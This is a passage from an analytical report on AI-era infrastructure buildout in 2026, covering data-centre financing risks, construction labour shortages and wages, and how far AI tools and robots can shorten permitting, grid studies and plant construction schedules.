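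AI could make a water plant cheaper, but borrowing terms matter more. Cutting construction costs by 10% would save about 58 cents per thousand gallons at 5% interest, while borrowing at 5% instead of 10% would save $3.67.

### Money in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totals their full-year plans at $720–740 billion. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, the quarterly total including Oracle was $230.4 billion, $31.8 billion more than the five companies' operating cash. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash.

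The others drew on savings or raised money. The same five companies sold $218 billion of highly rated bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Since then, Alphabet, Google's parent company, has planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta has planned to sell $95 billion.

Investors have become less willing to pay for this construction. The big technology companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. In a November survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large data-centre operator to announce a spending cut within six months.

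OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and 20% below its target, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The news contributed to another fall in technology shares on 4 December, when South Korea's main index dropped 5.2%. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that OpenAI has reduced its latest funding round but still has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

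The AI boom has had less effect on the wider American economy than its size suggests. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. If both reversed, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, without a recession. Furman warns that these estimates come from only one model.

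His analysis also suggests that the boom raises borrowing costs for cities, because it adds demand to an economy already at full employment and so pushes up interest rates. An extra percentage point of interest would matter little to an AI company, but it would add nearly 70 cents per thousand gallons to the cost of Inner Harbor's water.

Epoch AI concluded in August that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. That is less certain after the autumn, but probably still true of the strongest companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November, during the sell-off. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, but it did so because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

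Power plants are a small part of the cost of a campus. At $5 billion per GW, the 75 GW of on-site equipment that SemiAnalysis counts as on order would cost $375 billion, about half of what the four largest spenders plan to spend in 2026. Complete campuses of that size would cost about $3.1 trillion. A long loss of confidence could therefore stop many power plants, because nobody would buy the computers they were meant to power.

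Van Nieuwerburgh expects far more, with 183 GW of American capacity completed by 2032 and $10.3 trillion invested from 2025 to 2032. That would mean opening more than 20 GW a year, about three times the most the country has ever connected in a year. Equipment and grid shortages seem likely to keep construction below that forecast even if investors are willing to fund it.

### When a plant outlives its customer

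A gas plant can run for 30 years, but AI chips may be obsolete in five, and nobody knows which AI companies will still be growing by then. Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year once the equipment arrives, according to Tom's Hardware. Its third-quarter revenue was running at about $67 billion a year, so it needs to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered.

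If the $5 billion plant's customer stops paying after five years, the owners still owe about $3.26 billion of the $3.75 billion they borrowed. If they can sell the plant for only half its cost, they lose their entire stake, and the lenders are about $760 million short unless a guarantor pays.

Lenders can protect themselves by requiring repayment within ten years, which raises the yearly payment from $375 million to $553 million. That would be a serious burden for a utility's customers, but a growing AI company could afford it.

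Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion campus project in Louisiana to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion of the roughly $30 billion cost. Meta will rent the campus for five consecutive four-year terms, starting in 2029, and can leave at the end of any term. If it leaves and the campus sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta has to pay the difference. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this flexibility, along with keeping the debt off Meta's balance sheet, costs over $5 billion in extra interest. The lenders are fairly safe as long as Meta can pay.

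That guarantee covers the campus but not the power plants, which belong to the utility Entergy. Meta originally contracted to buy their electricity for 15 years, perhaps half of the plants' working lives. If Meta leaves after that and no other large customer replaces it, Entergy's household and business customers could end up paying for plants they don't need. The financial guarantees in the new federal permitting law are meant to reduce this risk, but a guarantee that ends with the contract does not cover the years after it.

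Off-grid plants spare the public most of this risk but leave more of it with their owners, who can't sell the power to anyone else without a grid connection. Owners can sell the machines, since buyers are already taking over turbines from failed projects and small engines are fairly easy to move, but they have to leave behind the pipeline, the foundations and the air permit. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, many owners would be selling at once, so the high resale prices of 2026 are a poor guide to what they would get.

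A desalination plant may not be needed once it rains. Melbourne ordered one during a long drought, which had ended by the time the plant was finished in 2012. The state government ordered no water from it until 2016, while customers paid roughly A$600 million a year under the contract. Corpus Christi will face the same risk if it signs with IDE, because the city would have to pay for the water even when its reservoirs are full.

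## Construction labour

A company with its permits, equipment and loans in place still needs hundreds of people to weld, wire and align the plant. Few of them can do each other's jobs, and a new recruit takes years to learn one.

### The trades

The hardest work in building a combined-cycle gas plant is on the steam side. Boilermakers assemble the pressure parts of the boiler that captures the turbine's exhaust heat. Pipe welders join the steam lines, and inspectors X-ray the joints and reject any with hidden flaws. Millwrights align the turbine to within thousandths of an inch. Other types of plant need a different mix of skilled site workers, known as craft labour.

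| Plant | Trades it relies on most | Who else wants them |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | Boilermakers, pipe welders, millwrights | Refineries, gas export terminals |
| Piston engines | Electricians, millwrights | The data centre next door |
| Fuel cells | Electricians, but no boilermakers or pressure welders | The data centre next door |
| Solar with batteries | Electricians, equipment operators, labourers | Data centres, other builders |
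| Desalination or water recycling | Pipefitters, electricians, instrument technicians, concrete crews | Refineries, city waterworks |

Large gas plants need about half a construction worker per megawatt at the peak of construction, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The 546 MW Palomar plant in California peaked at 283 workers. The 1,875 MW Guernsey plant in Ohio, built fifteen years later, peaked at close to 1,000. At that rate, a 1 GW plant would need about 530.

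The data centre beside the power plant needs far more workers. In *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, another SemiAnalysis article, Bontigui, Wen and Ontiveros (2026) estimate that a 50 MW hall peaks at about 300 workers and that the 1.2 GW Abilene campus needed over 9,000. Holbrook and colleagues say the power plant can account for a fifth to a quarter of the peak workforce on a gigawatt campus. If that campus needed as many workers per megawatt as Abilene, the plant's share would be less than a tenth, so Holbrook and colleagues are probably assuming that the halls are built a few at a time.

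Boilermakers are the scarcest of these workers. The United States has 10,200 of them. About 800 leave and need replacing each year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the trade to shrink. If boilermakers make up a tenth of a gas plant's peak crew, 20 gigawatts of plants under construction at once would need about 1,060 of them, or about a tenth of the national total. Hiring that many could be hard because most boilermakers already have work repairing refineries and existing power plants.

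An apprenticeship in one of the main trades usually takes four or five years, nearly all of it paid work on building sites. *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026) reports that apprentice electricians at a union training centre near Washington, DC, are in class only about two days a month. Texas requires 8,000 hours of supervised work, or about four years at 40 hours a week, for a journeyman's licence, which allows an electrician to work without supervision.

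A qualified worker can't always move between jobs either. States license electricians separately, although since November 2025 Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licences (KSAT, *Data center boom strains Texas homebuilders’ need for electricians*, 2026). Welders have to pass tests for particular metals and types of joint. An electrician who has wired houses for twenty years may never have worked on a power plant's high-voltage switchgear.

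### How short of workers builders are

The most quoted estimate comes from *ABC* (2026), a press release from the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors. It estimated that American construction needed 349,000 "net new workers" in 2026 and would need 456,000 in 2027. The association's model converts forecast growth in construction spending into jobs, at 3,450 per $1 billion, and adjusts for vacancies, unemployment and retirements. Most of the 349,000 would replace people who retire, so the figure does not measure how much the workforce has to grow. Contractors benefit from a larger supply of workers, and the association used the release to ask for a new work-visa system.

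SemiAnalysis estimates that data-centre projects will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Its model estimates the hours these projects will need from each trade in each state, then compares them with the workers the projects could attract. The demand curve that Bontigui and colleagues describe leaves out the labour that factory-made parts would save. SemiAnalysis sells its model to investors, some of whom are deciding whether to buy shares in the makers of those parts.

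The estimated shortage of 288,000 workers looks too high. At 2,000 hours a year each, they would work 576 million hours. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that the mechanical and electrical work in a data hall takes 12,000 hours per megawatt, so these workers could fit out 48 GW in a year, nearly seven times the national record for connecting data centres to the grid. Even if foundations, shells and power plants doubled the hours, the workers could still build 24 GW. The estimate may include workers for many projects that won't go ahead for other reasons.

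Goldman Sachs estimates how far employment in the kinds of construction that serve data centres has risen above its normal trend since 2022. Its estimate was 319,000 jobs in December 2026, up from 212,000 in June, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. This is evidence that builders have found many workers, rather than evidence of a shortage. But the estimate rose by 107,000 in six months, while the whole industry added only 93,000 jobs in a year. Many of the extra workers must therefore have come from other kinds of construction, unless the trend has changed.

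The construction labour market is tight, according to official data, but firms can still hire. Construction unemployment was 3.2% in November, the lowest for that month since at least 2000, according to Contractor's *Construction Unemployment Falls to 3.2%, Putting Pressure on Wages*. Specialist contractors on non-residential projects, who do most of the wiring and piping in data centres, accounted for 87% of the year's job growth, while employment in home building fell by more than 1%. Construction firms had 259,000 vacancies at the end of October, 63,000 more than a year earlier (Contractor's *Construction Job Openings Fall to 259,000 in October*). That total is smaller than the worker shortage SemiAnalysis predicts for data centres alone.

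Pay is probably the best guide to how scarce workers are. Average hourly pay in construction rose 4.3% in the year to September, according to Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026). The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that economists expected pay across all industries to rise about 3% in the year to November. BIC Magazine reports increases of more than 7% a year for electricians. These figures suggest that electricians are hard to find but that the general shortage of construction workers is mild.

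When employers say there is a shortage, they usually mean they can't hire enough people at the pay they are offering. A company that offers more can nearly always fill its own vacancies, but the country as a whole can't add workers as quickly, because someone drawn into the trade by higher pay this year takes about four years to become a licensed electrician. Until then, higher pay mostly leads people to work longer hours, put off retirement or leave one site for another. A rich AI company can therefore get the workers it needs mainly by paying more, but the supply of labour still limits how fast the industry as a whole can build, and that supply grows slowly.

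Immigration enforcement may be lowering that limit. *The U.S. construction industry's need for labor is soaring* (Ma, 2026) reports that, according to the Associated General Contractors of America, enforcement has worsened shortages and delayed projects. But the association represents employers who want more workers, and a rival association admits that it is unclear how many undocumented workers have left the industry. The effect may be smaller on power plants than on housing, since undocumented workers are more common in roofing and drywall than in licensed trades. The evidence isn't good enough to estimate either effect.

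### What higher pay would cost an AI company

A crew that peaks at 530 might average 300 over two and a half years, or 750 worker-years. For pay, take one of the apprentices Hsu interviewed, who earns $43 an hour and works 60 hours a week. With overtime at time and a half, that is about $3,010 a week, or $150,000 over 50 weeks. The labour for a 1 GW gas plant would then cost

750 × $150,000 = $112.5 million

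or 2.25% of the $5 billion that Holbrook and colleagues give for an off-grid plant. Tripling everyone's pay would add $225 million, which is 4.5%.

This figure is probably too low. Palomar and Guernsey did not need the batteries and spare generators of an off-grid plant, and the calculation leaves out supervisors, lodging, pensions and the contractor's overheads. Cost studies of ordinary combined-cycle plants usually put construction labour at around a fifth of the total, partly because those plants cost much less per megawatt. The table therefore shows how the answer changes with labour's share. Its last column uses the $8.9 billion a year that a finished 1 GW campus would lose while waiting for power.

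| Labour's share of a $5 billion plant | Labour bill | Extra cost if pay triples | Waiting time that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25% | $112 million | $225 million | 9 days |
| 10% | $500 million | $1 billion | 41 days |
| 20% | $1 billion | $2 billion | 82 days |

If labour is 20% of the plant's cost, tripling pay would raise the total by 40%, which would be ruinous for most builders. An AI company would still gain overall if the extra workers let it open its campus three months sooner.

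It would have to pay more at the data centre too, because electricians there would soon hear about the new rate. At 12,000 hours per megawatt, fitting out a gigawatt takes 12 million hours, or 4,000 worker-years at 60 hours a week. That is more than five times the number in the power-plant example. Tripling pay from $150,000 a year would add $1.2 billion, about 3% of the $41 billion cost of a complete campus.

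No company has needed to go that far. Bontigui and colleagues report that Crusoe raised wages by 30% to attract workers to Abilene. Nationally, installation and maintenance jobs at data centres pay 42% more per hour than similar jobs elsewhere, according to an analysis by the job site Indeed cited in PYMNTS's *Data Center Gold Rush Sparks Big Paydays for Electricians* (2026).

### Abilene's homebuilders

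Gene Lantrip, a homebuilder in Abilene, has needed about two months longer to build each house since work on the Stargate campus began. Lantrip's electrician lost two lead workers and several helpers to the data centre, which Lantrip says pays double. Scotty Wristen, who owns a local electrical firm, can afford about $20 an hour, while the data centre offers $35 plus overtime and a living allowance (TechSpot's *AI data centers are delaying Texas housing projects by hiring away electricians*). According to the opinion site Townhall, Wristen told CNBC in December 2026 that the campus paid "at least triple" and that one company had lost 42 workers in a day.

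Longer hours and overtime help reconcile these accounts of the pay gap. The data centre's hourly rate is 75% higher, but its weekly pay is about triple, even before the allowance. A 60-hour week at $35 an hour, with overtime at time and a half, pays $2,450, while a 40-hour week at $20 an hour pays $800.

Lantrip has much less reason than Crusoe to offer that pay. If a builder has borrowed $250,000 for a house at 8%, a two-month delay costs about $3,300 in interest. The same delay to a finished 1 GW campus would cost about $1.5 billion. If labour is a third of the cost of building a house, raising every trade's pay by 75% would make the house 25% more expensive, and few buyers would pay that to move in two months earlier.

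Abilene is an extreme case because it is a small city next to one of the largest building sites in the country. PYMNTS notes that elsewhere the boom has partly replaced other work, because office and home building had already slowed. Even so, 58% of firms in a 2026 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America said data centres had increased competition for workers (Hansen, 2026, *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms*). Nearly half felt pressure to raise pay.

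The effect on public services may matter more than delays in building houses. In Detroit, a firm that repairs underground electrical cables has been sending crews to a new OpenAI data centre, leaving fewer people for the same amount of repair work, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Everybody Wants That Money’*. Water utilities also employ electricians and pipefitters, and they can't easily raise wages without charging residents more.

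New waterworks would also cost more. If labour is a fifth of the cost of Corpus Christi's Inner Harbor desalination plant and pay rises by half, the plant would cost 10% more. At 5% interest, that would add about $5 to the monthly bill of a household that uses 9,000 gallons of the plant's water. The increase is small, but the council has already rejected the plant twice, largely because of its cost.

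### Longer hours, travel and training

Overtime is the quickest way to get more work out of the same people. An electrician who goes from 40 hours a week to 60 works 50% more hours but gets less than 50% more done, because tired people work more slowly and make more mistakes. Some data-centre crews work ten hours a day, seven days a week. Entrepreneur reports that the television host Mike Rowe met electricians under 30 at a Texas site who were earning $240,000 to $280,000 a year.

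Developers also bring workers in from other states. The Spokesman-Review's *AI, the electricians and the boom towns of Central Washington* describes hundreds of electricians who had moved there for the overtime, which could bring their take-home pay to $2,800 a week. One had been on the road full time for six years and hoped to retire at 43 or 45, so high pay can shorten careers as well as attract recruits. Travelling crews help only if regions are busy at different times, and data centres are now going up in many states at once.

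Some AI companies are paying to train construction workers. Meta has put $115 million into an academy for electricians, welders, plumbers and fibre technicians in Louisiana, Ohio, Indiana and Texas. The course is free, and graduates are guaranteed a job with one of Meta's contractors, according to Axios' *Meta launches $115 million data center job guarantee* (2026). The recruitment firm Zero G Talent says the course lasts five weeks. That is too short to qualify as an electrician, so the academy can supply helpers but not the licensed workers who have to supervise them. The helpers may also struggle at first. Boyd Worsham, who runs a national training organisation for the industry, told Hansen that he found the largest data-centre sites overwhelming even after his 45 years in construction.

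A $50 million programme that Google supports aims to ease the longer-term shortage by raising the yearly intake of apprentice electricians in selected areas from 19,500 to 30,000 within three years. The extra 10,500 a year would equal about half of the roughly 20,000 electricians who leave the trade nationally each year. Apprentices do useful work from the start, but the first full-sized class would not qualify until about 2033 or 2034, and some of them could qualify after the boom has ended.

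### Moving the work into factories

A builder can also reduce the number of people needed on site by prefabricating parts of a data centre. Factory workers mount switchgear, pumps or cooling equipment on a frame, wire and test it, and send it to the site as one unit. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that this can cut mechanical and electrical work on site by about 63%, from 12,000 hours per megawatt to 4,500. For a gigawatt, again with 60-hour weeks, that means 1,500 worker-years on site instead of 4,000. Site hours for licensed electricians fall even more, by about 85%.

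Much of this labour moves to factories. Factory workers earn almost as much as site workers, $33 an hour against $34 before overtime and site bonuses, but not all of them need licences, they get more done in an hour, and they can work while another crew is still pouring the foundations. Robots are also easier to use in a factory than on a building site.

The overall gains are smaller than the 63% figure. By the same estimates, a fully prefabricated 50 MW hall takes about 36% less time to build and costs about 8% less than one assembled entirely on site. Crews still have to prepare the ground, and they can test the whole system only once it is in place. Large units are also hard to move. One truck carrying a large backup-power unit tipped over in West Virginia. A load more than about 16 feet wide can need a review of the bridges on its route, which takes one to three weeks in each state.

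The quality of factory-built units is in dispute. They are supposed to pass more than 95% of their checks without rework, compared with 60% to 70% for work done on site. But some data-centre operators and contractors told SemiAnalysis that the units were unreliable and that crews had to fix them on site, which used up the time saved.

The 63% figure applies to data halls and may not hold for power plants, because turbines and engines already arrive largely assembled. The remaining opportunities for prefabrication are in the electrical rooms, pumps and pipework around them, which some manufacturers now sell as ready-made units. Prefabrication at a neighbouring data centre might also help the power plant by freeing electricians to work on it.

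### Why construction has not become more productive

Factories have improved their methods for decades, but construction seems to have become less productive. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson calculated in 2023 that the inflation-adjusted value added by each American construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Over the same period, value added per worker roughly doubled across the whole economy.

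Some of this decline may be measurement error. If statisticians treat the extra cost of a safer, better insulated building as inflation, they will not record the improvement. Researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics used separate price indexes for different types of construction and found rising productivity in several of them, including industrial buildings. However, Goolsbee and Syverson also counted finished homes per worker, which avoids most of the price problem, and found no sustained growth by that measure either.

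Economists disagree about the cause. Edward Glaeser and several colleagues argue that land-use rules keep projects small, which prevents builders from growing large enough to invest in better methods. Others blame one-off designs, or the number of separate subcontractors on each site, who often have to wait for one another. An AI-driven company could repeat one design many times and coordinate the subcontractors better, but it couldn't change the land-use rules.

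Recent data centres offer some support for the idea that one-off designs are to blame. A complex two-storey building in Ashburn, Virginia, took 18 to 20 months, according to Bontigui and colleagues. The developer QTS finished a much larger single-storey building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in about 11 months, using a simple steel frame with the same bay repeated throughout. QTS could choose an easy design because it had plenty of cheap land, which builders in crowded cities usually lack.

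This approach works well for a power plant with 620 identical engines but only partly for a desalination plant. The membranes come in standard racks, but the shape of the intake and outfall depends on the local seabed, and crews have to build them on site.

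## Project work that AI and robots can do

Before construction starts, most of the work on a power or water plant is searching, calculating and writing, and AI can now do a good part of it. Robots have also taken over a few jobs on site, mainly on solar farms and in earthmoving. The savings on single tasks are often large, but whole projects gain much less because many of those tasks are not on the critical path.

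### Sites and designs

To find a site for a gas plant, a developer compares land prices, zoning, flood risk and the distance to pipelines and power lines. Public maps and records hold most of this information, and software can search a whole state in minutes. James McWalter, whose company Paces sells such software, has promoted the idea of a one-person power developer. Because he is a vendor, a finished plant would be better evidence than his claim. One person might manage this, but would probably spend most of the day negotiating with landowners, lenders and town councils.

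AI could also help a developer decide whether to stay in a grid queue. Before the first round of studies, PJM publishes a model of its network so that developers can judge whether to proceed or withdraw, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). A human team might test a few scenarios, but an AI-driven company could test hundreds, each with different rival projects dropping out. It could then leave early if its share of the upgrade costs looked too high in most of them.

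In design, AI can draft layouts, pipe routes and parts lists, and check whether a pipe runs through a beam. Few independent studies have timed this work. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which digital twins, computer models that engineers update to match the real project, cut schedule delays by about 20%. With that reduction, a project heading for a ten-month overrun would finish about eight months late instead.

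### Grid studies

The most impressive trial was at MISO, which operates the grid in much of the Midwest. Software called SUGAR took ten days to repeat a study that had taken nearly two years by hand, with largely similar results. Rosner described the trial to other grid operators in March 2025, in *Commissioner Rosner's Letters to ISOs/RTOs Regarding Interconnection Automation*, and a later FERC document identifies the software. SUGAR also found more than 99% of the network constraints that MISO's existing software had found, according to Westphal's *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation*.

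The comparison probably overstates the software's advantage, because SUGAR was repeating a study whose inputs people had already settled, while the original staff presumably had to chase missing data and start again when developers withdrew. MISO hopes to cut its whole process from three or four years to one by its 2028 cycle, S&P Global reports. But its 2022 and 2023 cycles have fallen behind again despite the automation, according to RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)*.

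Other operators have had similar results. *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026), written for a clean-energy trade group, reviewed all seven American regional operators. It found that automation had made it faster to build network models and, at MISO, to finish the first studies, but it found no strong evidence that plants were connecting sooner. Projects still withdrew, which forced new studies, and late equipment, local permits and unfinished power lines were causing as much delay as the queue itself.

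PJM has begun using HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project, to read applications. HyperQ picks out passages that staff should check, according to PJM (2026). Tapestry claims that its software processed all 811 applications in under an hour, according to the aggregator gentic.news. PJM stopped taking applications on 27 April and announced the qualifying ones 14 weeks later, on 3 August. If Tapestry's claim is true, reading took up very little of the screening time. PJM is still evaluating the tool.

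PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) makes it possible to estimate what faster simulation would save. One group began with 306 projects, of which 130 reached the third round. The three rounds of simulation took 120, 183 and 152 days on average, or 455 in total. Facilities studies, which work out the design and cost of new grid equipment, took 136 and 152 days and ran alongside the last two rounds. If the simulations became instant and nothing else changed, the facilities studies would still take 288 days:

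455 − 288 = 167 days saved, or about five and a half months

PJM has already signed agreements with 51 GW of plants, but developers have abandoned many of them or are waiting for state permits and equipment.

### Permit and licence documents

Nuclear plants need more safety paperwork than any other kind of plant, so American laboratories have tested AI on it. At Idaho National Laboratory, Sinha Roy and colleagues used a Microsoft tool to write one chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical small reactor. Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the draft estimated that the tool would save about half the time needed to write the document by hand.

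The reviewers also found serious mistakes. The draft described boric acid controls and an emergency cooling system that this type of reactor doesn't have. It gave the reactor an output of 600 MW, although the test building can take only 20 MW. It also contained scraps of conversation between the AI agents. The laboratory's secure system offered only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models would probably do much better. The saving is the reviewers' estimate, and nobody timed a human team on the same chapter.

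The Department of Energy ran another trial with the startup Everstar, in which AI converted an existing safety analysis into the format that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires for a commercial licence. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the AI produced a 208-page chapter in about a day, while a team would take four to six weeks. A reviewer compared the result to a first draft, and reformatting an analysis is much easier than producing one.

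OpenAI and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory worked with 19 specialists in federal environmental reviews to build DraftNEPABench, which tests how well AI agents can draft sections of a review from long technical reports. The laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes agents that revise their drafts much as a human analyst would. The agents reduced drafting time by up to 15%, according to AI Productivity's *OpenAI and PNNL Build Benchmark for AI-Assisted Federal Permitting Drafts*. If drafting took a quarter of a two-year review, that would save less than a month.

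The 15% figure dates from February 2026, and newer agents may save more. Even perfect drafting would not eliminate the fixed comment periods or the time officials need to check what they receive.

### Buying, supervising and operating

The evidence that AI helps with procurement and scheduling is weaker. An AI can ask every supplier for a quotation, compare the contracts and redo the schedule overnight when a delivery is delayed. On site, software can compare daily photographs with the design and flag a missing pipe support before a wall hides it. That should prevent some rework, though a worker still has to install the support.

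Gas plants and waterworks already run mostly on automatic controls. AI can detect a failing bearing or a clogged membrane earlier, which lowers costs but doesn't make a new plant open sooner.

### Robots on solar farms

Solar farms suit robots unusually well because workers repeat the same few movements hundreds of thousands of times on fairly open ground. The best-documented machine is Maximo, which lifts panels onto their supports. PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026) reports that Maximo's makers finished installing 100 MW of panels at the Bellefield solar farm in California in March 2026, eventually using four units.

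Each Maximo robot places 400 to 500 solar panels a shift. An executive involved with an earlier version told The Robot Report that a human crew places 250 to 300 a day. Crews working with Maximo install up to 24 panels per worker-hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. At that rate, if a robot places about 50 panels an hour, at least two people are working with it. The earlier version had to be towed by a tractor and attached each panel at only one point.

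Bellefield's 100 MW took about 180,000 installation cycles. Four robots, each placing 450 panels a shift, could place that many in 100 shifts. Forty robots would take about 400 shifts to place the 4 GW of panels needed to supply a steady 1 GW without a grid connection. That is fast enough to be useful, but people would still have to do the wiring and build the batteries and the electrical plant. If placing panels takes a fifth of the labour on a solar farm and output per worker on that task doubles, total labour falls by only a tenth.

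The Chinese manufacturer Trina says its robot can install up to 90 panels an hour, three to four times as many as people can, according to Solarserver's *Trina* (2026). That implies 22 to 30 an hour by hand, which fits the crew figure above, but 90 is the robot's maximum, not its average over a working day. Another Chinese machine is working on a large solar plant in Algeria, according to *AI-powered 9-ton tracked robot for large-scale PV construction* (2026). EcoPortal's *Un robot automatiza una de las tareas más repetitivas* (2026) describes a robot that drives the piles supporting the panels, which keeps workers away from the hammer.

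In Terabase's Terafab system, robots and driverless vehicles run a small production line beside the solar farm. The owner of a 457 MW project in Texas is using it for part of the site, according to pv magazine's *Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project* (2026). *Burns & McDonnell, Gritt partner on AI-powered solar construction* (Ojha, 2026) reports that one of America's biggest engineering firms plans to use a startup's robots on solar farms.

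### Excavators, drills and humanoids

Since August 2026, excavators have been digging with nobody in the cab at a water treatment project in Nevada and two other American sites. Bedrock Robotics makes the system, a set of sensors and computers that it can fit to an existing excavator in a day (Bedrock Robotics, 2026). The company first tested the machines for a year on working sites with human supervisors. A site manager still sets the plan, and contractors' crews do the rest of the work. Contractors are paying for the digging, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026). Paid work is better evidence than a demonstration, but reliable comparisons with a skilled operator's output are hard to find.

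Small machines for repetitive tasks have done best so far, according to *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026). Layout robots print the positions of walls and pipes on a concrete floor, which workers otherwise mark with tape measures and surveying instruments. The toolmaker DeWalt and its partner August Robotics say their floor-drilling robot drilled more than 90,000 holes in a data-centre trial and can work up to ten times faster than people. Workers still have to set up such machines, move them between areas and install whatever goes in the holes.

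Welding robots work mostly in pipe shops, where a clamp turns the pipe and an operator watches the joint. On site, orbital welders can carry a torch around a fixed pipe, but a fitter has to prepare and align the ends first. Humanoid robots have done paid work in factories and warehouses. The evidence for their use on building sites comes mostly from demonstrations, which provide little information about output over a full shift.

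### Why an unfinished site is harder than a factory

In a factory, engineers bolt the robot to a level floor and bring each part to it in the same position. On a building site, the robot has to travel to the work over mud, cables and temporary ramps, and the route it took yesterday may have a trench across it today. The site also differs from the drawings. A concrete wall can be a centimetre out of place, which a pipefitter adjusts for without much thought but which could cause a robot to drill into a steel bar.

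Excavation has the added difficulty that each scoop changes the ground, so the machine has to sense it again before the next one. But a hole a few centimetres too wide seldom matters, whereas a high-pressure steam weld allows almost no error. The welding is also often in a cramped corner where the next joint is at a different angle. This is probably why robots have come into use for solar panels and excavation long before boiler work.

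Coordinating robots from several suppliers is another obstacle. Maximo's chief commercial officer, Nick Hegeman, told PV Tech that each robot changes a contractor's planning, purchasing and site logistics, and that taking on ten robot suppliers at once would be impossible. An AI-driven contractor might manage this better because it could replan every crew's day in minutes, but it would still need machines that can do the remaining jobs.

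### Work the law reserves for people

American law makes particular people answer for much of this work, whether or not a machine could do it.

| Role | What the law usually requires | Who could supply the person |
|---|---|---|
| Professional engineer | A licensed engineer seals designs filed with public authorities and must have controlled the work | An engineering firm |
| Responsible official | A senior officer certifies that a Title V air permit application is true, accurate and complete | The company that owns the plant |
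| Electrician | Licensed people do or supervise most wiring; rules and exemptions vary by state | An electrical contractor |
| Water operator | A certified operator runs a community's drinking-water plant, with one available for every shift | An operating company or the city |
| Reactor operator | People licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handle the controls | The plant's operator |
| Company director | In Delaware, where many American companies register, every director of a corporation must be a human being | The company's owners |

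The rules leave some gaps. A plant that makes only cooling water doesn't need the certified operator that a city waterworks needs. Federal safety rules require certified operators for most construction cranes but set no equivalent licence for excavators, which makes an empty cab much easier to introduce. (Someone competent still has to inspect the trench every day if people work in it.)

An AI-driven company could therefore have very few employees, because it could hire an engineering firm, a contractor and a plant operator whose licensed staff would fill most of these roles. It would still need some people. The official who certifies an air permit application must first make a reasonable inquiry, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying something false. An engineer who seals drawings without supervising the work can lose their licence.

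These people would have to keep up with the AI. At two minutes a page, an official would need nearly 22 hours to read Project Jupiter's 648-page air permit application. That is manageable for one plant, but a company filing a hundred such applications a year would need a full-time reader with the authority and courage to refuse to sign.

The plant also needs a legal owner. An AI system can't own property or be sued, so a company has to hold the permits and pay for any harm. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software could control a limited liability company with no human members, but other scholars dispute this. Even if Bayern is right, a company with no people and no assets except one power plant could not pay for a serious accident, so its lenders, insurers and regulators would probably insist on a guarantor.

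### How much of the schedule AI could remove

The hypothetical 500 MW gas plant from the start of this report took 48 months from the decision to build. Finding a site, signing a customer and choosing a turbine beforehand adds six months, for a total of 54. If the developer could get a turbine in 12 months instead of 36, the total would be 48 months. The table estimates how much time AI could save in both cases with the tools of late 2026.

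| Step | Normal months | Months AI could remove | Earlier opening, 36-month turbine | Earlier opening, 12-month turbine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site, customer, choice of turbine | 6 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Permits | 18 | 1–4 | 0 | 1–4 |
| Detailed design | 12 | 3–6 | 0 | 0 |
| Turbine manufacture and delivery | 36 or 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foundations and buildings | 12 | 0–2 | 0 | 0–2 |
| Turbine installation | 8 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
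| Commissioning | 4 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Whole project | 54 or 48 | | 1–5 months (2–9%) | 2–11 months (4–23%) |

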